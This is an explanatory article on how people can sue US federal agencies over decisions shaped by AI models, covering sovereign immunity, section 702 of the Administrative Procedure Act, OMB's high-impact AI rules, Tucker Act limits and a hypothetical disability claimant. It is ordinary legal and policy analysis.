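# Suing US federal agencies over AI decisions in benefits, policing and immigration

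## Federal AI decisions and the rule that the government must consent to be sued

A person can sue the United States government only where Congress has consented by statute. This rule, called sovereign immunity, applies whether artificial intelligence (AI) shaped the decision or an official reached it alone. A statute that gives consent is called a waiver. For people who want an agency to change what it did, not pay money damages, the main waiver is section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Lawsuits over model-driven decisions, meaning agency decisions whose outcome an algorithm or AI model sets or materially shapes, mostly have to proceed under that general law.

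### What federal agencies use AI for

The Social Security Administration's (2024) inventory of its AI uses includes Quick Disability Determinations, a model that scores new disability applications using data from millions of earlier ones. It identifies applications where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is readily available, so that staff can process them first. The model does not deny benefits, but applications it does not select stay in the ordinary queue. The agency also plans to improve a tool for analyzing medical records, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*.

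The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had 50 AI uses in 2025, up from 19 a year earlier, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Nine of them, including facial recognition, have the government's "high-impact" label. The Department of Justice, which oversees the FBI, withheld some information from its list of AI uses, citing legal and policy limits on what it may share.

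Immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by comparing their faces or fingerprints with agency records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, both parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began using it in May 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). ICE is also connecting its data systems and already had 12 AI applications in operation, according to Kimery's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (2026).

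Most agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The April 2026 version of the combined 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies rated 445 high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that 215 of those, nearly half, belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs. An unofficial register, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, has the same totals and lists a stated appeal process for only 16 uses. According to the register, a blank field shows only that an agency did not report something, and the agency may still have done it.

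The totals are only a rough guide. Government Executive measured growth of 105 percent from 1,757 uses in 2024, while the 70 percent in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies a starting point nearer 2,100. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, largely because it began to list research projects. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* counts only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses as in operation or in a pilot. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national security uses elsewhere, which are exempt. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies need not list many off-the-shelf products individually, but they must do so for any high-impact use.

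### What agencies owe the public when a use is high-impact

The high-impact label comes from Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. OMB applies the label when an AI output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses qualify, including deciding whether a person remains eligible for a benefit, detecting fraud against government services, identifying suspects or faces for law enforcement, and assessing the risk that a foreign national poses. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI here, so the memorandum would not cover a simple filter that flags everyone with two addresses, even if it cut off many people's benefits.

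For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help build the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must then monitor performance, train operators, keep suitable human oversight, take feedback from users and the public, and offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The appeal duty applies only "when appropriate", and an agency may meet it by extending an existing appeal process.

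Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place or stop using the system. OMB exempted pilots of limited scale and duration. It also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would raise overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Whether a member of the public can enforce these requirements in court depends on what counts as reviewable agency action.

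Compliance was uneven. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department and Veterans Affairs said they had complied. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was incomplete. The Energy Department relabeled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among the departments that had posted no update. They may still have done the work, since OMB asked agencies to document their compliance and be ready to report it, but outsiders could not check.

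Homeland Security posted its update in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard entries. ICE had retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to abscond while a case was pending. ICE had also moved a license plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard entries it had previously completed. An inventory entry may be the only public record available to someone who suspects that a model influenced her case, so deleting information from it makes her suspicion harder to check.

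Much of the argument concerns the words "principal basis". FedScoop found 110 uses across the government that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. In January, DHS put 46 of its active uses in that category and accepted 51 as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers pull information out of records. DHS said the tool outputs only standardized address data, which is not the principal basis for any decision. This reasoning has some merit, since OMB recognizes that AI can be part of a sensitive process without driving the outcome.

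Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects to a broader version of the defense, in which DHS points to the human who reviews the output. OMB's text partly supports that objection, because it allows AI to be found high-impact with or without human oversight. A reviewer's presence therefore cannot settle the question, and the agency still has to show how much the output mattered.

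Doubts about classification extend beyond DHS. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April, and that its inspector general later told it to classify them better. But DHS draws the sharpest criticism. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have fallen short of even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that in October 2026 DHS adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses.

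### Waiver, cause of action and jurisdiction

The executive branch sets these rules for itself and can relax them. A lawsuit brings in an outside judge, but the first obstacle is sovereign immunity. The doctrine came from England, where nobody could sue the Crown in its own courts without its permission. Its defenders say that Congress, which controls public money, should decide when lawsuits may draw on the Treasury. Critics answer that the Constitution's text contains no such rule and that immunity can leave an unlawful act without a remedy. Courts still apply it strictly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), they will not infer a waiver of immunity from a statute's history or background; Congress must state it clearly in the text.

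Three statutes contain the main waivers. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), as amended in 1976, lets people sue over agency action, but not for money damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows damages for certain wrongs that agency employees commit in the course of their work. The Tucker Act covers breach of contract and some other money claims, and it sends many of them to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court in Washington.

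Besides a waiver of immunity, a plaintiff needs a cause of action, which is the legal right to bring the claim, and a court with jurisdiction, which is the power to hear that kind of case. In an ordinary APA suit, section 702 supplies the waiver. The APA also gives a cause of action to a person who has been harmed by a "final agency action" and has no other adequate remedy in court. A final action is, roughly, one that completes the agency's decision process and has legal consequences. Jurisdiction comes from 28 U.S.C. § 1331, not from the APA. Section 1331 lets federal district courts hear cases that arise under federal law.

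A man held overnight by federal agents because of a mistaken face match might sue in district court under the APA for $50,000. The court can hear federal questions, but he would lose on immunity because the APA's waiver does not cover money damages. If he instead asked only to erase a risk score on which no agency had yet acted, the damages limit would not apply, but he would have no cause of action under the APA without a final agency action. Jurisdiction can fail separately, because Congress has given the courts of appeals exclusive power over some agency orders, and a district judge must dismiss a challenge to one of those orders even if it is otherwise sound. Immunity and jurisdiction overlap in practice, since a court also lacks jurisdiction over any suit that no waiver covers.

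Plaintiffs have a few narrower options outside the APA's cause of action. They can bring an ultra vires claim, which alleges that an official acted with no legal authority at all, or seek mandamus, a court order requiring an official to perform a clear duty that involves no discretion. The Supreme Court has also allowed some damages suits for constitutional violations against individual officers, but not against agencies.

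If a plaintiff clears these hurdles, the judge asks whether the agency broke the law or acted in a way that was "arbitrary and capricious", but does not decide the facts afresh. The "arbitrary and capricious" test checks that the agency considered the relevant factors and explained itself reasonably. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes this as a long-standing accommodation in which agencies keep records and give reasons, and judges examine those so that they need not repeat the expert work. But in *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of judges deferring to an agency's reading of a statute.

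### Why many benefits offices and police forces fall outside the APA

The APA defines an agency as an "authority of the Government of the United States". The definition covers executive departments and independent regulators but excludes Congress, the federal courts and military authorities in the field in wartime. The Supreme Court has held that the President is not an agency. Because the courts are excluded, similar tools can fall under different legal regimes. ICE and federal probation officers both score people for risk, but probation officers work for the judiciary and ICE is part of an executive department, so only ICE is an agency under the APA.

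The APA applies only to authorities of the United States, so it does not apply to states, counties or cities. This excludes a large share of the decisions people might expect it to cover, because states run Medicaid, food assistance and unemployment insurance, much of it with federal money, and most police officers work for a state or local force. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* describes one such state system, an Arkansas algorithm that cut disabled people's home care. People challenging state or local decisions usually sue the officials under section 1983, a civil-rights statute with its own rules on immunity.

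Whether a decision counts as federal depends on who makes it, not on the tool they use. Froude notes that border agents have used license plate readers from the company Flock, which can track cars across the country and which many local police departments also use. A border agent who searches that network acts for the United States, but a city detective who runs the same search does not. A driver who objects to both searches would need to rely on two different bodies of law.

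### A claimant to follow through the law

An invented case illustrates the questions that follow. Ruth Pratt lives on a federal disability benefit of $1,000 a month from the Social Security Administration. A fraud model compares records about beneficiaries and flags her file. An employee agrees with the flag and stops the benefit. The letter to Pratt mentions "inconsistent information" but not the model. Six months later, she has lost $6,000 and is behind on her rent.

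The model in Pratt's case is fictional, but Chad Bungard, chief strategy officer in the Social Security inspector general's office, has said that "the government is looking towards AI to fight fraud" (Graham, 2026, *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). A model like Pratt's would fall under two categories on OMB's presumption list, fraud detection and continued eligibility. The agency could still reply that its employee's judgment, rather than the score, was the principal basis for stopping her benefit. OMB's appeal requirement may also add little for her, since Social Security already has an appeal process. The Social Security Administration posts its AI inventory and its M-25-21 compliance plan online, and Pratt could look for the model there, though she could not learn from an entry whether the agency had used it in her case.

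Pratt wants her monthly payment back, the missing $6,000, and a court order that stops the agency from using the model. To succeed, she has to win on the questions below. A judge may take up the threshold issues in a different order, and losing on any of them can end the case.

1. Has Congress waived immunity for this kind of suit?
2. Is the $6,000 "money damages", which the APA's waiver excludes, or does the claim belong in the Court of Federal Claims?
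3. Which act can a court review: the decision to adopt the model, the flag on her file, or the letter that stopped her benefit?
4. Does she have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court can remedy, and can she show that a model played any part in it?
5. Does another statute bar review, or require her to finish Social Security's own appeals first? Immigration law has its own restrictions, and policing cases raise separate difficulties.
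6. Do the agency's reasons hold up against the administrative record, the material it considered when it decided?
7. Did she get the notice and the chance to be heard that the Constitution's guarantee of due process demands?
8. If she wins, can the judge order relief for her alone, or also stop the agency from using the model on everyone else?

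## What section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act waives

### Suing an official to reach the government

Before 1976, people who wanted to stop a federal agency from doing something often sued the official in charge instead of the United States. They argued that an official who broke the law was not acting for the government, so an order against him would not be an order against the government. The leading case on such suits was the Supreme Court's *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Corp* (1949).

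The War Assets Administration, a federal agency, agreed to sell surplus coal to a company. The agency believed the contract required a deposit in advance. When the company offered a letter of credit that the agency found unsatisfactory, the agency treated the contract as broken and arranged to sell the coal to another buyer. The company asked a court to order the head of the agency not to deliver the coal to anyone else.

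The Court ruled against the company without deciding who had read the contract correctly. The government can act only through people, so a court that controls what an official does with government property also controls the government. The justices recognized two exceptions. A judge could stop an official who exceeded his statutory powers, and could stop one whose powers, or use of them, violated the Constitution. But an official who made a mistake while using a power he had was still acting as the government. The agency head had the power to sell coal and to refuse delivery, so even a wrongful refusal was the government's act, and the company would have to seek money afterward.

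Under *Larson*, a court's power to hear a case could depend on whether the plaintiff was right about the official's authority, which was often in dispute. Even a constitutional claim could fail if the remedy required the government to act rather than just stop doing something. Leaving aside the special statutes on benefits, someone whose monthly payment stopped because an official misread a computer match would have had a weak case. The official had the power to stop payments, and restarting them would require the government to act.

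The APA had provided for judicial review since 1946, but its text did not mention immunity. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, proposed an amendment. Its *Statutory Reform of the Sovereign Immunity Doctrine* (1969) objected that the government could still use immunity to block some suits "regardless of the merit of their claims". The House Judiciary Committee's *Procedure for Judicial Review of Certain Administrative Agency Action* (1976) said the bill's purpose was to remove immunity as a bar to judicial review.

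The result was *Public Law 94-574*, approved on October 21, 1976. Until then, a plaintiff who relied on section 1331, the general statute on federal questions, needed at least $10,000 at stake. The law also dropped that minimum for suits against the United States, its agencies and its officers, according to the Justice Department's *Effect of Declaratory Judgment Act and Administrative Procedure Act*, an archived guide for government lawyers. The $6,000 that Pratt has lost so far would not have met the old minimum on its own.

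### What each sentence does

Section 702 appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* and has four sentences. Only one of them, the second, waives immunity.

The opening sentence of section 702 dates from 1946 and sets out who may sue. It entitles a person to judicial review if she is "suffering legal wrong because of agency action", or if agency action has harmed her "within the meaning of a relevant statute". The Act defines "agency action" to include all or part of a rule, order, license, sanction or grant of relief, the denial of any of these, and a failure to act. The opening sentence gives plaintiffs a cause of action, but it does not express the government's consent to be sued.

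The waiver came thirty years later. It applies when a plaintiff seeks "relief other than money damages" over something that an agency, officer or employee did, or failed to do, in an official role or "under color of legal authority", which means using the powers of an office, even wrongly. A judge may not dismiss such a suit, or refuse relief, just because its real target is the federal government or because the government counts as an "indispensable party", meaning one whose absence would prevent the case from going ahead. The plaintiff therefore no longer has to show that the official was acting alone. The Justice Department calls this a partial waiver and gives three examples of the relief it allows: an injunction, a declaratory judgment (a ruling on what the law requires) and a writ of mandamus.

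The next sentence lets the plaintiff name the United States itself as the defendant, so she does not have to work out which official to sue or replace him when he leaves. The coal case is named after Jess Larson only because the official whom the company originally sued had resigned. If the judge orders the government to do something or to stop, the order must identify the officers responsible for compliance, by name or title, and their successors. An injunction for Pratt might name the Commissioner of Social Security, who would then have to answer for any failure to obey it.

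The final sentence places two limits on everything before it. First, it preserves "other limitations on judicial review" and a judge's power to dismiss a case on any other appropriate legal or equitable ground. A plaintiff still needs standing, for example, and must sue in time. Second, it does not allow relief when another statute that consents to suit "expressly or impliedly forbids the relief which is sought".

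### Whether the waiver reaches claims outside the APA

The waiver sentence does not mention final agency action, or even agency action, but the government has argued that the waiver covers only APA suits that challenge final agency action. The question matters most to people challenging something that does not look like an ordinary decision, such as a risk score or covert surveillance.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the government's position in *Trudeau v. Federal Trade Commission* (2006). Kevin Trudeau sold supposed cures through television infomercials. After he settled false-advertising claims, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) posted a press release headed "Kevin Trudeau Banned from Infomercials". Trudeau sued, calling the release misleading. He claimed that the FTC had exceeded its power to publish information in the public interest, and that it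 was punishing him for criticizing the agency, in violation of the First Amendment. The district judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the press release was not final agency action.

The appeals court found that the judge had jurisdiction. The waiver covers "an action" that seeks something other than money damages, and nothing in the sentence limits it to actions under the APA. The House and Senate committees both wrote that they wanted to end the immunity defense in "all" suits of this kind. Immunity therefore did not block any of Trudeau's claims, whether or not the press release was final agency action.

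He lost anyway, because the judges concluded that no reasonable reader would misunderstand the release. To reach that question, they assumed without deciding that he had a cause of action. Judges may assume this because a missing cause of action does not take away their power to hear a case, whereas immunity does.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, reached the same result in *Navajo Nation v. Dep't of Interior* (2017). The Navajo Nation claimed that the Interior Department had breached its duties as the Nation's trustee by failing to work out how much water the Nation needed from the lower Colorado River. The Nation did not tie this failure to any final agency action. The district court held that immunity barred the claim, reasoning that section 702 covered only final agency actions and constitutional claims.

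Two earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had seemed to conflict on whether section 702's waiver requires final agency action. In 1989 the court allowed constitutional claims by churches after immigration agents secretly recorded worship services at four of them in Arizona. In 1998 it rejected a dairy producer's APA claim because the agency had not taken final action. In *Navajo Nation v. Dep't of Interior*, the court reconciled the two decisions by holding that the waiver covers every claim that does not seek money damages, while the final-action requirement applies only to claims brought under the APA. The court sent the Nation's trust claim back to the district court. It rejected the Nation's separate environmental claims for lack of standing, a requirement that section 702 does not remove.

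The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reads the waiver more narrowly. The Alabama-Coushatta Tribe claimed ancestral rights to about 400,000 acres in East Texas and objected to how federal agencies issued drilling permits and leases and sold timber there. In *Alabama-Coushatta Tribe of Texas v. United States of America*, Chief Judge Stewart (2014) held that immunity barred the whole suit. He wrote that every plaintiff who relies on section 702 must identify a specific "agency action", and that the tribe had challenged how agencies ran several programs in general. It had given the number of permits and leases but had not contested any particular one.

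The courts disagree less than these results suggest. Stewart agreed with the D.C. Circuit that a claim outside the APA does not require *final* action. But he required some identifiable agency action for every claim, and he treated finality as part of the waiver when a plaintiff sues only under the APA. In the D.C. and Ninth Circuits, an APA claim that attacks a whole program will usually fail too, but because the plaintiff lacks a cause of action rather than a waiver of immunity.

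The text favors the broader reading, since the words the Fifth Circuit requires appear only in the first sentence of section 702. Two arguments support the narrower reading: courts interpret waivers strictly in the government's favor, and the executive branch supported the 1976 bill on the understanding that suits would remain subject to the APA's other limits. But the first proviso already preserves those limits, so a judge can enforce the final-action rule against APA claims without also reading it into the waiver.

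According to *Navajo Nation v. Dep't of Interior*, the Third, Sixth, Seventh, Eighth and Federal Circuits also took the broader view, and the Fifth appeared to be alone. That count is from 2017, so a plaintiff would need to check for later decisions in her own circuit. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service still cited the D.C. Circuit's case for the point that section 1331 gives district courts jurisdiction over constitutional and other non-APA claims against agencies.

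The disagreement could decide a challenge to an AI system. Suppose travelers claim that border agents' use of face recognition violates the Constitution, but none can point to an order or sanction resulting from it. In the Ninth Circuit, immunity would not bar their suit, although they would still have to prove standing. In the Fifth Circuit, the government could argue that they had attacked a program without identifying an agency action.

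The Alabama-Coushatta Tribe also asked for discovery, the process in which each side must hand over evidence, to learn which permits were pending. Stewart refused, partly because the public could already get information about permits on federal land. People who suspect that a model affected their cases could try to distinguish the tribe's case by arguing that no comparable public record exists for them, but they would still have to identify an agency action.

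### When another statute forbids the relief

The second proviso stops plaintiffs from using the APA to avoid limits that Congress placed in a more specific waiver. The main case on how it works is the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Match-E-Be-Nash-She-Wish Band of Pottawatomi Indians v. Patchak*.

The Interior Department took land in Michigan into trust for a tribe that planned to open a casino. David Patchak, who lived nearby and expected more traffic and crime, sued under the APA. He argued that the department could acquire land only for tribes that had federal recognition in 1934. The government relied on the Quiet Title Act, which lets people sue the United States over who owns a piece of land, except Indian trust land. It argued that this exception barred any suit that would undo its title to such land.

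The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice Elena Kagan asked whether the other statute deals with the same type of grievance as the plaintiff's. If Patchak had claimed to own the land, the exception would have barred his suit, because Congress had written specific rules for ownership claims and he could not avoid them by citing the APA. If he had complained only that the casino harmed the environment, the Quiet Title Act would not have applied. His actual suit fell between these two examples, because he wanted to strip the government of its title but did not want the land for himself. Kagan concluded that this was an ordinary APA claim.

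The government also argued that a neighbor's lawsuit could disrupt a tribe's plans just as much as a rival owner's could. Kagan granted that the argument had some force but said it was one for Congress to consider. The overlap in subject matter was not enough to bar the suit.

The approach helps people who challenge how an agency reached a decision, because they can often argue that their grievance differs from the one a specific statute covers. It helps less when they want exactly what that statute regulates. Under this proviso, the government most often invokes the Tucker Act, arguing that a suit is really a contract claim. The proviso applies only to statutes that consent to suit. If a law instead closes the courts to some kind of dispute, the government would rely on the first proviso and on the APA's separate rule that its review provisions do not apply where "statutes preclude judicial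 review".

### Claims that an official had no authority

Ultra vires claims are older than the APA. Courts once heard them under their general power to grant injunctions, because no statute gave people a right to challenge most agency decisions. An ultra vires claim can both overcome sovereign immunity and provide a cause of action. Under *Larson*, an official who exceeds his statutory powers is not acting as the government, so immunity does not protect him. Plaintiffs have had less need of that argument since 1976, because section 702 now waives immunity for these suits as well. Today they usually bring an ultra vires claim to get a cause of action when the APA does not provide one.

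Lawyers disagree about whether plaintiffs can still bring the kinds of claims that courts heard before the APA. Some maintain that the APA is the only route, so a plaintiff who cannot meet its conditions has no claim. *Ultra-APA Ultra Vires Review* (2021), a student article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that the older claims survive, and that the APA's restrictions should apply to them only where those restrictions match requirements that courts imposed before the APA.

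The Supreme Court's *NRC v. Texas* (2025) preserved the older claim but made it very hard to win. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel. Texas and a business called Fasken challenged the license, but the governing statute allowed only a "party" to the licensing proceeding to seek review. Neither was a party, because Texas had never asked to intervene and the commission had denied Fasken's request. The Fifth Circuit heard their case anyway, reasoning that anyone may challenge an ultra vires action, and canceled the license.

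The Supreme Court reversed. The majority warned that ultra vires claims could become "an easy end-run" around the limits in review statutes. To succeed, a plaintiff must show that the agency went entirely beyond the powers Congress gave it and violated "a specific prohibition" in a statute, not just that it arguably misread the law. The plaintiff must also have had no other meaningful and adequate way to obtain judicial review, and a statute may rule out ultra vires claims altogether. The majority repeated an earlier judge's comparison of such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", the long throw that a losing football team tries in the last seconds. Texas and Fasken met neither condition. The majority considered theirs an ordinary argument about the scope of the commission's licensing power, and they could have reached court by intervening in the commission's proceeding.

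The Court divided six to three, but the dissenters did not adopt the ultra vires theory either. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that at least two legal experts thought the ruling might limit this kind of review, and that it could make both presidential and agency actions harder to challenge. The President is not an agency under the APA, so people who object to a presidential order often cannot bring an APA claim instead.

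Ultra vires claims can still succeed when the wrong person made the decision. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon found that officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had exercised "decisive authority" over which grants to end, although no statute gave them any. Congress had assigned grant decisions to the endowment's chairperson, who must normally hear from an advisory council before approving or rejecting an application. McMahon held that the mass termination was ultra vires and violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

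That reasoning might extend to an agency that let a model make decisions Congress had assigned to a particular official, but it comes from only one district court ruling. The government could also readily counter the argument wherever an authorized employee reviewed the output and signed the decision.

### Which of Pratt's claims pass

Pratt could challenge the loss of her benefit on four grounds. First, she could argue that the decision was arbitrary because the employee accepted the flag without checking whether the records were about her. Second, she could argue that the agency should have published its plan to use the model and invited public comments before using it, as the APA requires for many rules. Third, she could argue that the agency denied her due process by sending a letter that mentioned only "inconsistent information". Fourth, she could argue that the agency had no authority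 to use the model. If she asks only for a court order and not for the $6,000, section 702 applies to the four claims as follows.

| Pratt's claim | Immunity in the D.C. and Ninth Circuits | Immunity in the Fifth Circuit | Source of her right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary decision | Waived | Waived if there is final agency action | The APA |
| No public notice and comment | Waived | Waived if there is final agency action | The APA |
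| Denial of due process | Waived | Waived if she identifies an agency action; under the APA alone, it must be final | The APA, or the Constitution directly |
| No authority to use the model | Waived | Waived if she identifies an agency action; under the APA alone, it must be final | The APA, or an ultra vires claim |

The letter that stopped her payments is an identifiable agency action, so a suit over it has a good chance of getting past immunity, even in the Fifth Circuit. A suit over the flag alone is riskier there. A waiver of immunity does not settle whether the letter or the flag is final, or whether she must complete Social Security's own appeals before going to court.

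Her arbitrariness and notice-and-comment claims exist only because of the APA, so without a final action she would have no right to bring them in any circuit. She might still be able to bring her due process claim. In *Trudeau v. Federal Trade Commission*, the agency conceded that Trudeau could sue directly under the First Amendment, and Pratt could argue for the same treatment under the Fifth, which guarantees due process. A direct claim would cover only the constitutional violation, not arguments that the agency had also broken a statute or reasoned badly.

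Her claim that the agency lacked authority is her weakest if she has to bring it as an ultra vires claim. She would need a statute that specifically prohibits what the agency did, and it would not be enough that the statutes don't mention AI. The agency would also argue that she can already get into court through Social Security's appeal process. She would do better to make the argument under the APA, which requires courts to set aside action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction" or authority, because she would not need to find a specific prohibition.

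## Claims that involve money

Section 702 excludes suits for "money damages", but many suits that end with the government paying money do not seek damages in the legal sense. Damages are a substitute for something the plaintiff lost. The section's waiver covers specific relief, which is an order giving the plaintiff the very thing the law already entitled her to, even if that thing is a sum of money.

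### Bowen v. Massachusetts

The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988). The federal government shares the cost of Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, with the states that run it. Massachusetts claimed reimbursement for certain services, and the federal health department refused because it considered them educational, not medical. The state asked a federal district court to set aside the refusal. The federal government argued that Massachusetts was really seeking money, so the case belonged in the Claims Court, the predecessor of the Court of Federal Claims.

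The majority began with the text, which excluded "money damages" but not all monetary relief. As McMahon recounts in her ruling on the humanities grants, Massachusetts wanted "to enforce the statutory mandate itself", which happened to require a payment. It was not seeking compensation for harm that the refusal had caused.

The majority then noted that the district judge had reversed the department's decision without ordering it to pay any amount. Any reimbursement that followed would be a "by-product" of his reading of the Medicaid statute.

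The government also relied on the APA's rule that a plaintiff must have no other adequate remedy in court. The majority answered that the Claims Court could award money for past refusals but could not issue orders about future ones, which mattered because the state would be claiming Medicaid money for years.

Justice Antonin Scalia and two colleagues dissented. Scalia argued that a suit for an overdue sum is a suit for damages, however the plaintiff describes it, and that the majority had made it too easy to take money claims away from the Claims Court.

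### The limit in Blue Fox

In *Department of the Army v. Blue Fox* (1999), the Court ruled unanimously against a company that had tried to use the same waiver. The Army had hired a contractor to install a telephone system at a depot in Oregon, and the contractor had hired Blue Fox to do some of the work. The contractor failed to pay Blue Fox about $46,600 that it owed. The Army had not required the contractor to post a bond guaranteeing such payments, so Blue Fox sued the Army for an "equitable lien", a claim on the money set aside for the contract.

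Blue Fox argued that a lien is not damages, because historically courts of equity granted liens and courts of law awarded damages. The justices said this history did not matter. The contractor owed Blue Fox the money, and the lien would have made the Army provide a substitute for it.

Suppose a statute requires an agency to pay a clinic, but a fraud model blocks the payment. An order to release the payment is specific relief under *Bowen*. If the clinic also wants the agency to cover the interest on a loan it took out while it waited, that is compensation, and the APA does not waive immunity for it.

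### The Tucker Act

Even if a claim avoids the damages exclusion, the Tucker Act can still bar it through section 702's second proviso. The Act covers contract claims and claims for money under statutes, regulations and constitutional provisions that require the government to pay.

The Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally cannot tell an agency what to do. It cannot order the government to keep funding a grant or to continue payments during a lawsuit, as Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* explains. According to the Ninth Circuit's May 2026 decision in *Thakur v. Trump*, the Tucker Act therefore allows contract suits for money but implicitly forbids injunctions and declarations in contract cases. A plaintiff cannot avoid this limit by presenting a contract claim as an APA claim. For claims of up to $10,000, the plaintiff can sue in a district court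 instead under a related provision, the Little Tucker Act.

Many courts identify disguised contract claims using a test from *Megapulse v. Lewis*, a 1982 D.C. Circuit decision. They consider the source of the plaintiff's right and the type of relief she wants. A district court can hear the case if a statute or the Constitution gives her the right and the remedy, but she must go to the Court of Federal Claims if only a contract does.

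Grants are hard to classify under this test. A grant agreement often works like a contract, in which the government promises money for a project. But statutes and the Constitution also limit why an agency can cancel a grant, and a recipient may rely on those limits without claiming that the agency broke the agreement.

### The two emergency orders

The question became urgent in 2025, when agencies canceled thousands of grants. The Supreme Court has addressed it twice, both times on requests for emergency relief while the lawsuits continued.

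The Supreme Court case *Department of Education v. California* (2025) arose after the department cancelled more than 100 grants for training teachers. Eight states sued under the APA, arguing that this was arbitrary. A district judge temporarily blocked the cancellations and ordered the department to pay what it already owed and any new sums as they came due.

On April 4, 2025, five justices suspended that order. They repeated *Bowen*'s rule that a district court may set aside an agency's decision even if the government then has to pay out money. But they said the APA's waiver does not cover orders "to enforce a contractual obligation to pay money", and that the Tucker Act sends such claims to the Court of Federal Claims. They also gave weight to the government's statement that it was unlikely to recover the money once the recipients had it.

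Four justices disagreed. Justice Kagan pointed out that the majority's only precedent for departing from *Bowen* was *Great-West*, which was not an APA case. She called the reasoning "at the least under-developed, and very possibly wrong".

The other order came in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* on August 21, 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had told staff in internal guidance not to support work on diversity, "transgender issues" or COVID-19, among other topics. NIH then ended thousands of grants. A district judge set aside both the guidance and the terminations.

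Four justices would have suspended the judge's whole ruling, and four would have left it all in force. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote decided each part, so the terminations took effect again but the guidance stayed void. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations* (2025) describes her view that challenges to the guidance belong in district court and challenges to the terminations in the Court of Federal Claims.

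Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the four justices who would have left the ruling in place, thought that a court that could set aside the guidance could also set aside the grant terminations that resulted from it. Under Barrett's approach, a researcher could prove in district court that the guidance was unlawful and still not get her grant back there.

She may also have to bring her two cases one after the other, because the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the plaintiff has another suit pending on substantially the same facts. Barrett accepted that plaintiffs might have to choose between partial remedies. A plaintiff generally has six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, so a slow case in district court could use up much of that time.

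The distinction could matter to organizations that lose federal money because of an AI model. Suppose an agency tells its staff to cancel any grant that a model rates as high-risk. Barrett's reasoning would support challenging that instruction in district court, if a court can review it. But the Tucker Act would be an obstacle to an APA suit to restore a particular grant.

### How the appeals courts have applied the orders

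In *Thakur v. Trump*, the Ninth Circuit applied the NIH order to claims by University of California researchers who had lost grants from three agencies. The district judge had divided the researchers into two classes. One class argued under the APA that the agencies had sent form letters without explaining each decision. The appeals court held that the district court probably had no jurisdiction over that claim. The other class argued that the agencies had punished viewpoints they associated with diversity programs. The appeals court said this likely violated the First Amendment and left in place an order to reinstate those grants.

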